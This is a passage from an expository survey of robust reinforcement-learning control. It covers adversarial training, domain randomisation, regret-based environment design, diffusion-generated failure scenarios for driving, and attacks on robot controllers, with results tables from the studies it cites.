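Another policy, trained for 1,000 iterations, also beat the conventional controller, with a mean error of 2.77 metres against 5.96 under adversarial disturbances and 2.29 against 4.98 under random ones. All of these flights were simulated. Marquis and colleagues caution that the results depend on their particular formulation and tuning, and they leave flight tests to future work.

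### Why the minimax formula is no guarantee

If someone solved the minimax problem exactly, the solution would come with a bound: no permitted adversary could push the expected return below the minimax value. Training does not deliver this bound. Let ν̂ be the adversary that training actually produced. For any controller μ,

R(μ, ν̂) ≥ min over ν of R(μ, ν)

because the trained adversary can at best equal the worst one. The return on the training curve is therefore an upper limit on the worst-case return, where a guarantee would need a lower one. The gap can be wide, as the swapped adversaries of Vinitsky and colleagues demonstrated. The critic of Nie and colleagues has the same problem in another form, since a gradient search that misses the worst δ makes the controller look safer than it is.

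The end of training also does not indicate that the two policies have reached an equilibrium, because RARL stops after a fixed number of iterations. Pinto and colleagues assume that the maximin and minimax values are equal. This holds for their idealised game, but the values can differ for two networks that each represent a single policy. Training may then cycle, with the controller learning to counter the north wind, the adversary switching to the south, and the controller following, so that the final policy depends on when training stopped.

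The bound would also apply only to disturbances the adversary can produce through its own channels and within its limits. Pinto and colleagues justify the force adversary by treating a modelling error as an extra force, which works when the adversary can produce that force. The cart's worn motor has the same effect as a push of 0.2x, which never exceeds 0.2 on the track, so a controller that withstands every push up to 0.5 also withstands the worn motor. On Hopper, the adversary pushes only the foot, but the mass test changes the torso. Forces on the foot cannot in general reproduce the extra load of a heavier torso. RARL's success in that test is therefore an experimental finding that the minimax objective does not explain. That success gives no reason to expect the same result with a delayed sensor or a failed motor.

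Finally, the objective is an expected return, which rare failures hardly lower, so even the exact minimax controller could still fall occasionally.

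## Training against generated disturbances

RARL's adversary reacts to the controller at every step. A generator instead produces a whole disturbance or scenario, such as a payload mass, a stretch of terrain, or a sequence of sensor errors, and often does so before the episode starts. The simplest generator draws random numbers from ranges that an engineer sets by hand.

### Domain randomisation

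The engineer gives each uncertain quantity a range, such as 0 to 2 kilograms for the payload, 0.3 to 1.0 for the friction coefficient and 0 to 40 milliseconds for the sensor delay. Before each episode, the program draws a value from every range, usually uniformly, and builds the simulated plant from these values. The controller then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning to raise its average return over all the draws. Because there is no opponent, this training avoids the instabilities of a two-player game. In the friction tests by Vinitsky and colleagues, this method beat the adversarial ones on two of the three robots.

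Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) point out in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that a good average does not guarantee good performance on a specific, difficult configuration, and that the draws do not become harder as the controller improves. Independent draws also rarely produce structure. If each cell of a grid contains an obstacle with probability 1/4, a wall across ten particular cells appears about once in a million draws. Yu, Xu and Liu (2025), whose *ADEPT* is a method for off-road robots, note that terrain built from a few adjustable parameters may not resemble natural ground.

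The uniform distribution is used for convenience. In the example above, it makes slippery floors as common in training as dry ones, so the average return in training is not the average return in operation.

A learned generator can reproduce structure that independent draws almost never produce. It can also concentrate on the disturbances that the current controller handles badly.

### Attacker and defender networks

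*Adversarial Learning of Robust and Safe Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bortolussi, Cairoli and colleagues, 2020) adapts the design of generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network generates artificial examples, such as images, while a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The paper replaces the generator with an attacker, which produces disturbances, and the discriminator with a defender, which is the controller.

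The two networks compete over a safety score from signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. For a car following another, the requirement is that the distance between them always stays within a minimum and a maximum. The score, called robustness, measures how far the recorded signal could shift before it broke the requirement. Suppose the limits are 2 and 10 metres and the distances in a short run are 6, 5, 3 and 4 metres. The margins to the nearest limit are 4, 3, 1 and 2 metres. The score is the smallest margin in the run, which is 1 here. A negative score means the requirement was violated.

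Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a random starting state.
2. The attacker receives what it can observe of this state, together with some random numbers. It outputs the coefficients of a polynomial in time, which sets the leading car's acceleration for the whole run. The random numbers allow it to produce different manoeuvres from the same start.
3. The defender outputs a polynomial for the following car's acceleration.
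4. The simulator computes the run and its score.
5. The program traces the score back through the simulation to the attacker's weights and adjusts them to lower it. After a set number of such updates, it adjusts the defender's weights to raise the score.

The last step needs a differentiable simulator, while RARL needs only the simulator's outputs. The polynomials keep the manoeuvres smooth, so an attacker limited to low-degree polynomials cannot produce a rapid series of jerks.

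Bortolussi and colleagues tested the trained defender on a platoon, a line of cars that travel close together. They trained it with one leader and one follower, then gave each additional follower a copy. The leader was either controlled by the trained attacker or made to accelerate suddenly, brake suddenly, or do both in succession. In 10,000 simulations of each case, every car kept its distance within the limits. The cars started 5 to 7 metres apart at 2.5 to 3 metres per second, or about 10 kilometres per hour. The experiment didn't include a controller trained without an attacker, so its results don't show how much the attacker contributed.

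In a second task, cruise control, the attacker shaped the road's elevation and the defender had to hold a constant speed. Bortolussi and colleagues treat this as a baseline test because a road does not react to the car. They state that the learned controller has no worst-case guarantees and suggest adding a shield, a separate mechanism that corrects unsafe commands.

### A similar name for a different method

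Generative Adversarial Control Networks also use a GAN, but the generator outputs the control command. In *Disturbance-Aware Neuro-Optimal System Control Using Generative Adversarial Control Networks*, Chu, Lam and colleagues first record the commands of an optimal controller on many examples. This controller receives the future disturbance as an input, which no real controller could. The generator then learns to issue commands from the current state alone, while the discriminator learns to distinguish them from the optimal ones. The training objective also penalises the squared difference between the generated and optimal commands.

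The disturbances come from a fixed formula, a mixture of uniform noise and a sine wave, and nothing in the method searches for harmful ones. On a linear system with purely random disturbance, the average cost was:

| Controller | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Optimal controller with knowledge of the future | 7.19 |
| Generative Adversarial Control Network | 12.30 |
| Ordinary GAN | 12.30 |
| Network trained on the squared difference alone | 14.44 |
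| Better of two robust predictive controllers | 28.72 |

The robust predictive controllers plan for the worst disturbance within a bound, so they accept worse average performance. On a simulated cart and pole, the average pole angle was 0.180 radians with Chu and colleagues' method, 0.182 with the better robust controller and 0.078 with the optimal controller. Chu and colleagues show that a network can imitate an optimal controller fairly well under a familiar kind of disturbance, but they do not test training against generated disturbances.

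### Choosing scenarios by regret

An attacker network, like RARL's adversary without a force limit, can choose a disturbance that no controller could withstand. Suppose the cart from the earlier examples starts in the middle of its track, and its motor can move it by at most 0.8 per step. A constant push acts on the cart, and the return is the number of steps it stays on the track, up to 100.

| Push | Return of u = −0.5x | Best possible return | Regret |
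|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 100 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 9 |

A minimax attacker chooses a push of 0.9, where the controller's return is lowest. Training against it is of little use because the push overpowers the motor, and even the best controller leaves the track after ten steps. Regret, the difference between the best possible return and the controller's own, is largest at 0.6, a push that the controller u = −x withstands indefinitely.

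Dennis and colleagues introduced unsupervised environment design, in which the engineer leaves some parameters of the simulated environment open and an algorithm sets them to suit the current controller. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes this as a game between a student and a teacher, in which the teacher picks environments by their value. Domain randomisation is the special case where every environment has the same value.

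To estimate regret, one needs the best possible return, which nobody knows for a complicated plant. The method of Dennis and colleagues, PAIRED, approximates it with a second controller:

1. An adversary network sets the open parameters.
2. The controller under training (the protagonist) and a second controller (the antagonist) each run several episodes in the resulting environment.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
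4. The adversary and the antagonist update their weights to raise this number, and the protagonist updates its weights to lower it.

The adversary gains nothing from an impossible environment, because the protagonist and antagonist fail equally in it. If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the antagonist earns more on easy tasks, so the adversary gains most from the easiest task that the protagonist still fails. The tasks therefore become harder as the protagonist improves.

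Regret also has a theoretical advantage that minimax training and domain randomisation lack. Suppose every run is clearly a success or a failure, and returns differ more between the two classes than within either. Dennis and colleagues proved that if some controller succeeds in every environment where success is possible, then the controller with the smallest worst-case regret does too. As with the minimax value, the theorem applies only to the exact solution, which training is not guaranteed to reach.

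Dennis and colleagues trained navigation agents in grids with obstacles, then tested them on human-designed mazes. Each figure combines ten trials from each of five training runs.

| Test | PAIRED | Minimax adversary | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% solved | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED is clearly the best of the three, though its agents still failed most of the trials.

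A second experiment used the Hopper robot, with an adversary that added torque to each joint. The limit on the torque rose over 300 training iterations from a tenth of the controller's own strength to its full strength, and after that nothing constrained the adversary. The minimax adversary then drove the controller's return to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible. PAIRED's controllers also coped better with changed masses and friction. The comparison shows the harm a badly chosen force limit can do, but it does not show that PAIRED beats RARL when RARL's limit is well chosen.

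If the antagonist also fails, the estimate of regret is zero even when the environment is solvable, so the adversary is not rewarded for choosing that environment. Other methods approximate regret differently. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) still treats the approximation of regret as an open problem and proposes a new approximation. According to *TRACED* (2025), the ACCEL method makes small changes to environments where the estimated regret was high, and the CENIE method also favours environments that lead the agent into unfamiliar states and actions.

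Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) found in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can stop too early even when regret is computed exactly. In some environments, no policy can reduce regret below a certain level, for instance because the agent cannot observe information it needs. Once these environments have the highest regret, the adversary selects only them, and the agent stops improving elsewhere. Their refined objective lets learning continue in the remaining environments.

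### Diffusion models as environment designers

PAIRED trains its adversary by reinforcement learning. In *Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, Chung, Lee and colleagues (2024) observe that such generators are unstable to train and cover only part of the possible environments, so they use a diffusion model instead. To train one, a program adds noise to examples in small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to reverse each step. The trained network then starts from pure noise and removes it step by step to produce a new example similar to the training data.

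Chung and colleagues first train the diffusion model on randomly generated environments, so by default its output amounts to domain randomisation. While the controller trains, a second network, the environment critic, learns to predict the distribution of the controller's returns in a given environment. They estimate regret as the average of the best predicted returns minus the average of all predicted returns. At each denoising step, the program calculates how a small change in the environment would affect this estimate and shifts the sample towards higher regret.

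The target is a distribution over environments e with

p(e) ∝ exp(ω × regret(e))

where ω sets the strength of the guidance. If ω is zero, all environments are equally likely. For the three pushes in the cart example, with regret divided by 100 and ω = 3, the probabilities are 5%, 89% and 6%. The generator thus favours the instructive push but still produces the others. Chung and colleagues report better performance than earlier methods in unfamiliar mazes and on unfamiliar terrain for a simulated two-legged walker.

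The regret estimate depends on how much the controller's own returns vary. If the controller fails every time in an environment, even a solvable one, its best return equals its average return, so the estimated regret is zero, the same as in an environment where it always succeeds.

ADEPT aims for medium difficulty directly. It gives each existing terrain the weight

exp(−(s − s*)²/σ²)

where s is the robot's success rate on that terrain, s* the desired success rate, and σ the tolerance. With s* = 0.5 and σ = 0.2, a terrain that the robot crosses half the time has a weight of 1, and one that it crosses 90% of the time has a weight of 0.02. ADEPT adds noise to the terrains, averages the noisy versions by weight, and lets the diffusion model remove the noise to form a new terrain. More noise produces less familiar terrain, so the program adds more when the collection becomes too uniform. In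 the experiments of Yu and colleagues, the resulting policy outperformed those trained on hand-parameterised and on natural terrain.

### Learning to generate collisions

An engineer who wants to know how a controller crashes needs disturbances that cause crashes, not ones of medium difficulty. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models to generate collisions at a simulated crossroads. An autonomous car enters from the south, and another car, the intruder, enters from any of the four directions. Both cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple rule that sets a car's acceleration, so the controller under test is not a neural network. The disturbance is the error in the intruder's measured position and velocity, represented by four numbers at each of 23 time steps.

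There is no set of recorded failures to learn from, so the model generates its own training data:

1. Draw random starting situations and sequences of sensor error, and simulate them.
2. Record the smallest distance between the cars in each run. A distance of zero is a collision.
3. Train the diffusion model on these runs. The model receives the starting situation and a desired smallest distance, and it generates a sequence of errors.
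4. Ask the model for distances within the most dangerous tenth of the last batch, and simulate what it generates.
5. Add the new runs to the data, find the distance that marks the most dangerous tenth of the new batch, and train on all runs below it.
6. Repeat from step 4 until this distance reaches zero or stops falling.

Each round brings the samples closer to a collision. Training took 5 to 30 rounds, or 16 to 90 hours on one graphics processor.

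To collect reference collisions, Wang and colleagues spent three weeks running about 770 million simulations with ordinary random errors, which produced at least 1,000 collisions for each direction. They also compared the models with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a Gaussian distribution to the most dangerous samples. Coverage in the table is roughly the share of the reference collisions that have a generated sample nearby.

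| Intruder from | Collisions per million runs, ordinary errors | Diffusion | Cross-entropy | Coverage, diffusion | Coverage, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.45 | 213,400 | 0 | 0.80 | – |
| West | 22 | 9,400 | 6,900 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 93 | 16,000 | 13,800 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 757 | 4,800 | 13,000 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

When the intruder comes from the south, the diffusion model raises the share of collisions about 147,000-fold, while the cross-entropy method finds none. When the intruder comes from the north, the diffusion model raises the share only about sixfold, and more than 99% of the samples do not end in a collision. The cross-entropy method produces more collisions there but covers only about half as much of their variety as the diffusion model does. Wang and colleagues see a trade-off in which a generator that reaches the less likely kinds of failure also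 produces more harmless samples.

### Planning around generated failures

The same approach can help a car while it drives if the generator is fast enough. In *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) compressed each diffusion model from 1,000 denoising steps to one. They trained the one-step model to imitate the original's samples, using a discriminator trained to tell the two models' samples apart. This cut the time to generate 1,000 samples from 25 seconds to 0.28 seconds.

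The compressed models' output was less varied. For the north, coverage dropped from 0.90 to 0.20, while the share of collisions rose from 0.5% to 2.3%. The model's output had apparently narrowed to a few of the most likely failures. Coverage also fell from 0.78 to 0.58 for the east and from 0.43 to 0.31 for the west.

At each time step, the planner generates 200 error sequences, simulates them and keeps the 40 runs in which the cars come closest. It then computes the accelerations that keep its own car as far as possible from every position the intruder takes in those runs. Near the crossroads, where the models no longer apply, the planner reuses the last batch. It selects the intruder states consistent with its measurements and brakes as hard as the most threatening one requires.

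| Controller | Runs | Collisions per 10,000 runs | Runs that missed the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | 130,000 | 2.23 | 86.7% |
| Planner with generated failures | 130,000 | 0.85 | 85.6% |

These rates correspond to 29 and 11 collisions, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.002). The tests used ordinary random errors, so the improvement does not depend on the generator's own samples. However, both cars failed to reach their destination within 23 steps in more than 85% of runs.

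Nobody retrained a controller in this experiment. The generated failures are those of the old controller, because the simulations assume that both cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model. The planner avoids situations in which the old controller would have crashed, but it may have weaknesses of its own that the samples do not include.

### Steering realistic traffic towards failure

The intersection models generate sensor errors from a known Gaussian. Other drivers have no such simple distribution, and a generator free to move them at will can have them drive off the road or straight into the car under test. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, therefore start from a diffusion model that already generates realistic traffic, keep its weights fixed, and add a steering term u to each denoising step. In simplified form, they choose u to minimise

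E[ C(τ) + λ ∫ ½ |u/g|² dt ]

where τ is the generated traffic, C is low when the traffic causes a failure, and g is the amount of noise in the diffusion process at that moment. The expected value of the integral equals the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the steered distribution departs from the original one. A larger λ therefore keeps the traffic more realistic. In the program, a simpler rule replaces the full optimisation: it pushes each sample towards physical feasibility and, with an adjustable intensity η, towards a collision. The penalty is therefore approximate, and Guo and colleagues measure the realism afterwards.

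The method steers only a few vehicles. It first simulates the scene without interference and looks for groups of vehicles that repeatedly come close to colliding. A small language model then removes candidates that could not plausibly interfere, such as parked cars. The method builds a chain of influence from the remaining candidates, in which a distant vehicle disturbs another, which disturbs the one next to the car under test. It adds a rough plan of this chain to the sample partway through denoising.

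Guo and colleagues compared the method with five others on scenes from nuScenes, a collection of recorded driving, averaging over seven random seeds.

| Method | Runs with a collision | Realism score (higher is better) | Runs with a vehicle off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTG | 1.2% | 0.80 | 0.20% |
| DiffScene | 31.4% | 0.73 | 0.38% |
| Safe-Sim-opt | 37.1% | 0.74 | 0.26% |
| CCDiff | 39.9% | 0.70 | 4.11% |
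| STRIVE | 51.3% | 0.61 | 3.31% |
| Evaluation as Evolution | 60.3% | 0.74 | 0.14% |

On a second collection, nuPlan, and without retraining the traffic model, it caused collisions in 78.6% of runs, against 57.1% for Safe-Sim-opt. In a separate test, making the driving more realistic also reduced collisions. When the program steered only towards collisions, 87.9% of runs contained one, but vehicles left the road in 1.44% of runs. Adding the feasibility term lowered these figures to 51.4% and 0.10%.

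The realism score compares motion statistics between simulated and recorded traffic. It can show that cars accelerate and brake normally, but it does not measure how often such a collision would occur on a real road.

Guo and colleagues use the scenarios as a curriculum. They alternate between generating failures for the current driving policy and training the policy on them, and they raise η as the policy improves. They tried this on a rule-based policy that follows a graph of lanes. On the scenes used for tuning, its failure rate fell by 100% at η = 1 and by 43% at η = 2. Part of the improvement carried over to separate test scenes, where the failure rate fell by 30.0% to 37.5%.

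Guo and colleagues compare the retrained policy with the original policy. A comparison with a policy given the same amount of extra training on ordinary traffic would have shown how much of the gain came from the generated failures. The same generator supplied both the training and the test scenarios. They report that mean acceleration fell sharply on the test scenes, which they interpret as more conservative driving. A slower car avoids many collisions, and their measures do not include progress along the route.

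### Wrong frequencies and missing failures

A generator that searches for failures no longer produces disturbances as often as they occur in operation. At the crossroads, the search almost reverses the order of the risks. With ordinary sensor errors, collisions are most common when the intruder comes from the north, with about 520 times as many per run as when it comes from the south. In the diffusion models' samples, collisions are most common for the south and least common for the north. An engineer who ranked the risks by the generated samples would work on the wrong problem first. Reweighting the samples can recover the true failure rate under certain conditions, but it cannot account for a kind of failure that the generator never produces.

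The wrong frequencies also affect what a controller learns. If a fifth of all training episodes contain an error that leads to a crash, braking early improves average performance. In operation, such an error might occur once in 700,000 runs, and braking early would slow down all the others. A controller trained only on generated failures can therefore become too cautious for ordinary use. Mixing in ordinary episodes is a compromise, and the engineer has to choose the ratio.

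A generator can also miss whole kinds of failure. Wang and colleagues first trained a single diffusion model for all four directions. Collisions with intruders from the north quickly dominated its training data, and the model missed those from other directions. This imbalance is unsurprising, since the north accounted for about 87% of all collisions in the reference simulations and the south for one in 600, with equal numbers of runs from each direction. They solved the problem by training a separate model for each direction.

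This remedy worked because the direction of the intruder is an obvious way to divide the scenarios. Nobody would train a separate model for a kind of failure they hadn't thought of. Even the separate model for the west reached a coverage of only 0.43, and the one for the south missed some rare collisions involving unusual sideways movement.

Coverage is hard to measure. Wang and colleagues needed three weeks of simulation to collect their reference collisions, even though they had set the sensor error high enough to make collisions reasonably frequent. The reference has only about 1,000 to 1,900 collisions per direction, so it probably lacks any kind of failure that makes up one collision in 10,000, and the coverage score would not reveal whether the generated disturbances miss that kind of failure. For a plant with a slower simulator or a lower failure rate, such a reference may not exist.

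## Testing whether the robustness gain is real

The return on a training curve measures how well a controller handles the disturbances it was trained on. A separate test of the finished controller is needed to show whether it tolerates others. This test has five steps, each of which catches a different error.

| Step | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the controller's weights | The results describe a controller that was still changing, not the one that will run on the plant |
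| 2. Measure performance without disturbances | The controller became robust by doing its ordinary task badly |
| 3. Apply kinds and sizes of disturbance that training did not include | The controller learned to counter only the training disturbances |
| 4. Train a new adversary against the frozen controller | Random tests and the adversary from training both missed a weakness |
| 5. Report every training seed and every failure | A lucky training run or a good average conceals controllers that fail |

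Each step also needs a comparison with a controller that had the same amount of training without the special disturbances.

Freezing the weights also simplifies the fourth step. If the controller has no memory and does not change, an adversary can treat it as part of the plant. Finding the most harmful disturbance is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a single learner. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) based their attack on this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. Pinto and colleagues had already attacked RARL's frozen controllers, but with adversaries similar to those from training.

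### Performance without disturbances

Training for robustness can greatly worsen a controller's ordinary performance, and tests under changed conditions alone don't show this loss. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to balance a pole on a simulated cart. With a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the average error was 0.2 on the original plant and 17.6 on a plant with its length and masses multiplied by 1.5. RARL with a medium-strength adversary cut the error on the changed plant to 5.8, but its error on the original plant was 3.0, about fourteen times that of PPO.

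Scores relative to a controller's own undisturbed return can also mislead. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a benchmark, tested six controllers on a simulated moon landing and motorway, in 192 combinations of controller, attack and defence. The attacks slightly alter the measurements, and a score of 1 means the controller earns as much as it does undisturbed. The PPO controller for the moon landing scored 1.43 under one attack, apparently doing better than without it. Mohan and colleagues explain that this controller was hardly better than a random one, so the attack had little performance to reduce. On the motorway, the PPO controller scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every defence, as would a controller that ignored its measurements.

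The defences in this benchmark filter the measurements before they reach a trained controller, and some did more harm than the attacks. Under one attack, a moon-landing controller scored 0.79 without a defence and −2.02 with a detector that replaces suspicious measurements. Averaging the last three measurements raised another landing controller's score from 0.59 to 0.75. Mohan and colleagues describe this averaging as consistently strong, but it cut one motorway controller's score from 1.00 to about 0.54. The benchmark does not include adversarial training, so these results apply only to filters.

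### A robot that follows its operator

Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, examined where the lost performance goes. They count an output as an error if its loss, the measure of its distance from the correct output, exceeds a threshold, and they define three patterns:

- A transient error occurs at a single input, while all nearby inputs give good outputs. An example is one misread video frame.
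- A conditional error affects a region of inputs. The average loss is above the threshold inside the region and below it elsewhere.
- A systematic error affects every input, for example when a network always steers too far to the left.

They also generalised adversarial training. The engineer specifies safety domains, which are sets of inputs that all require the same kind of output. Training then minimises

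average loss on the examples + λ × average over the domains of the largest loss in each domain

where λ sets the weight of the worst cases. If each domain is a small neighbourhood of a training example, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training.

Training stops only when the largest loss in every domain is at most δ. Lechner and colleagues assume that the average loss on the examples does not fall below δ. The expected loss inside the domains is therefore no higher than the expected loss outside them, so errors tend to be conditional. The assumption already contains most of this result. The result compares two regions for the same network and does not establish that ordinary training would do better outside the domains.

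The experiment made that comparison on a real four-wheeled robot that follows a person from about one metre away. One neural network uses camera images to recognise the gestures that tell the robot to start or stop following. A second network receives scans from a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams, and chooses one of seven driving commands. Both networks learned from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning.

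Lechner and colleagues trained the camera network against changes of up to one or two steps per colour value, on a scale of 256 steps. People cannot see changes this small. The network's accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.4% to 92.8% with the one-step limit and to 71.9% with the two-step limit. In seven driving scenarios, it misread 2 gestures without adversarial training, 2 with the one-step limit and 18 with the two-step limit. Lechner and colleagues classify the errors as transient because they occurred in all seven scenarios.

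For the lidar network, the safety domains forbade driving forward when an object was close in front.

| Safety level | Beams that must read under 20 cm to forbid driving forward | Accuracy on validation data | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | – | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| 1 | Three neighbouring beams, others up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| 2 | One beam, others up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
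| 3 | One beam, others up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The failures at levels 1 and 2 were conditional errors, since they happened only while the robot was driving forward, close to the border of the safety domains. Each scenario that caused a failure at one level also caused failures at the higher levels. Even the level 3 network classified about half of the validation scans correctly, so its errors were not strictly systematic.

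An attacker can make the standard network command "forward" with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. The training method rules this out for the other three networks by computing an upper bound on the loss over each whole domain. But only the standard network completed every scenario in the driving tests. Which network is better depends on how often scans that cause such errors occur in operation, which the experiment does not measure. The experiment also involved only one robot, 1,825 training images and 2,705 training scans, so the evidence is too limited to support the title's full claim.

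### Whether robustness must cost performance

In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with newer training methods on autonomous driving, robot navigation and gesture recognition. The newer methods improved the trade-off slightly, but the loss of ordinary accuracy was still an order of magnitude larger than the gain in robustness. Other studies found no such loss. For example, the controllers of Nie and colleagues received more reward than TD3 even without disturbances.

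Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, argue that the trade-off is not fundamental. Assuming that measurement errors never change which action is best, they prove that the policy with the highest undisturbed return is also the best policy against the worst measurement errors. On their account, trained controllers are fragile because ordinary training minimises the average error of the predicted returns, which can leave large errors in a few states for an adversary to exploit. They therefore train the network to reduce its largest error.

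This argument depends on how often the assumption holds. Li and colleagues maintain that exceptions are very rare in complex tasks. Zhang and colleagues give a counterexample on a small grid with a target and several traps. When an adversary shifts the reported position by one cell, their agent repeatedly walks into a trap, even though it follows the optimal policy and has no neural network that could cause this. The proofs of Li and colleagues also assume a finite number of actions, but the cart from the earlier examples has a continuous range of commands, so almost any error in its measured position slightly changes the best command.

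The theory is still compatible with the robot experiment because it concerns the best possible policy, while Lechner and colleagues tested networks trained on a few thousand examples.

### Disturbances that training did not include

On the cart and pole, Glossop and colleagues compared two standard algorithms (PPO and soft actor-critic) with two adversarial ones (RARL and the adversarial populations of Vinitsky and colleagues). They applied noise, sudden steps, short impulses and two kinds of periodic wave to the pole, the commands and the measurements. The adversarial methods did not perform consistently better than the standard ones. With noisy pushes on the pole, they showed no significant advantage over PPO. When a constant error suddenly appeared in the commands or measurements, PPO did best overall.

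Glossop and colleagues then added noise during training, but this rarely helped. Controllers trained without noise performed best at nearly all levels of test noise. Training with noise on the pole improved performance slightly when the test noise was also strong, while training with measurement noise reduced the return almost to zero. Extending training from one million to two million steps did not change these results. The researchers suggest that the network failed to learn the behaviour of the plant and the noise at the same time.

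Domain randomisation worked much better on the same plant. The table gives the average error of PPO controllers trained with different ranges of pole length, along with ranges for the two masses. The standard pole length is 0.5.

| Test | No randomisation | Length 0.3–0.7 | Length 0.1–1.0 | Length 0.1–3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plant | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Length and masses × 1.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
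| Length and masses × 8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Random taps on the pole | 20.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The controllers trained on the two wider ranges did very well in the second row, but both ranges include a plant with 1.5 times the standard values, so these controllers had trained on similar plants. With eight times the standard values, the pole is longer than any in training, and even the best controller has an error of 3.6. The taps are a fairer test because the controllers had never been trained with an external force, and the benefit carried over to them. On a simulated drone, however, domain randomisation had no clear advantage.

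A controller can be robust to one kind of disturbance and fragile under another. According to Li and colleagues, Korkmaz (2023) found that even the most robust controllers of the time for Atari games remained vulnerable to image changes that did not depend on the particular policy. Robust Gymnasium, a benchmark by Gu and colleagues, provides tasks for testing this.

### New attacks on earlier defences

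Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary that adds a small error to every measurement the controller receives. The adversary observes the true state, and its reward is the negative of the controller's. They compared it with five simpler attacks on four simulated robots. The table shows results for two of the robots, each with a PPO controller and a "smoothed" controller, which was trained with a penalty for changing its commands in response to small measurement errors.

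| Robot and controller | No attack | Random errors | Strongest earlier attack | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, PPO | 5687 | 5261 | 268 | −872 |
| Ant, smoothed | 4292 | 4986 | 3412 | 2511 |
| Walker2d, PPO | 4472 | 3007 | 1336 | 1086 |
| Walker2d, smoothed | 4487 | 4867 | 3668 | 2908 |

Random errors do not reduce the smoothed Walker2d controller's return, but the learned adversary, with errors of the same maximum size, reduces it by 35%. Testing with random errors alone would miss this weakness. The adversary also makes Ant run backwards under the PPO controller, which explains the negative return.

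An older form of adversarial training, which used a weaker attack, did especially badly. Under the strongest of the six attacks, its controllers earned less than PPO controllers with no defence, with 291 against 636 on Hopper and 733 against 1086 on Walker2d.

Zhang and colleagues then trained controllers and adversaries in alternation, as RARL does. One version added the smoothing penalty and a network that also uses earlier measurements, which help because a false measurement may not fit them. This version had the highest return under attack on all four robots, but its return was still 16% to 46% lower than without attacks.

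Later in 2021, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* introduced an attack called PA-AD, which first computes how the controller's policy would have to change and then derives measurement errors to cause that change. It outperformed earlier attacks on Atari games and simulated robots, often with very small errors. Researchers should therefore always report the attack and the size of the errors alongside a robustness score.

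### Attacks on legged robots

*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The first was a simple controller that walks over flat ground in simulation. Four standard tests applied random forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis to the robot's body: constant pushes, pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and 0.2-second impacts. None of these tests caused a fall in 1,000 trials. An adversary with the same limits made the robot fall every time.

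Random tests can miss a failure that is easy to cause, as the cart shows. If pushes may be as large as 0.51, six full pushes in the same direction throw the cart off the track. If a tester draws each push at random between −0.51 and 0.51, the chance that the cart is off the track at a given step is below 6 in a billion, because the last push would have to be within 0.02 of the maximum, the one before it within 0.04, and so on.

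The adversary's reward also matters. Shi and colleagues penalise their adversary for every step the robot survives and reward it for tilting the body, shaking it or overloading the motors. When they instead gave it the negative of the controller's reward, as in RARL, it failed to topple the robot. A fall gives the controller a reward of zero, and the adversary could lower the controller's total further by keeping the robot upright and making it walk badly.

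They also attacked a much stronger controller from the winning entry in an underground robotics competition run by the US research agency DARPA. The adversary could change the speed command by up to 0.5 metres per second, falsify the measured orientation by up to 3 degrees, and push each foot with up to 15 newtons. It made the robot fall with any two of these channels but never with only one, so testing each kind of disturbance separately would have missed the weakness.

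The attack through commands and orientation also worked on the real robot. As in simulation, the robot lost its balance with errors of up to 3 degrees but stayed up with errors of up to 2 degrees. Such errors are realistic, since the robot's orientation estimate was at times wrong by almost 3 degrees when it walked across a flat indoor floor. But the adversary chose when the errors occurred, and the experiment does not establish how often they would occur in that order by chance.

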